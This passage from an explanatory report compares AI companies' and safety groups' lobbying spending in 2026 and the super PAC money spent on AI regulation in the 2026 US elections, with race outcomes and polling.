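Spending figures show a similar gap. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cover the third quarter of 2026. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report drawing on the *Financial Times*, covers the first half of the year. Legis1 totals the Center for AI Policy's filings.

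| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September 2026 | about $7.5 million | POGO |
| Google | January to June 2026 | about $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June 2026 | about $5 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million | digi.no |
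| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | digi.no |
| Center for AI Policy | December 2023 to March 2025 | $0.48 million | Legis1 |

Meta spent about twelve times as much on lobbying in three months as the Center for AI Policy did in sixteen. The comparison is imperfect because the companies' totals cover everything they lobby on, including taxes and chip exports, and one small group can't represent all safety groups. The companies also don't all lobby for the same policies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wants the government to have a legal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic also spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter.

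### Campaign money

Safety groups were much stronger in the 2026 elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, mainly from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic.

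*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending at $27.9 million on the industry side and $44.4 million on the side that wants more regulation, which includes groups backed by tech workers and teachers' unions. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another count of $79 million in all, across 68 seats. The much larger total in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), more than $180 million, measures contributions from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic. Leading the Future still had over $20 million unspent after the election. Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

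Spending on a single New York primary reached $21.3 million, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear whether the industry's most expensive victory gained it a vote. After that, the two networks largely avoided close races, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested seats in the general election.

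Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election. Two groups set out to punish eleven candidates friendly to the industry, and all eleven lost. Gage warns that most of the eleven were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the money is nearly impossible to separate from the swing to Democrats. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't establish a large change from 2023, because the NBC pollsters named the subject and Gallup's question about the country's most important problem does not. Voters also had a local reason to care about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

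Safety donors disagree about what their money is for. Some told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that they mainly wanted to stop industry spending from frightening candidates into silence. Guardrails Alliance, one of the two groups that target opponents, wants candidates who take AI money to lose and to know why they lost. Public First tried to build support in both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, while the Democrats it backed won.

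Leading the Future pointed out that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about passing one should build a broad coalition. The group wants light rules, so the argument is self-interested, but it is also correct. The election gave safety groups friendlier committee chairs but fewer of the Republican allies they'll need to pass a bill.
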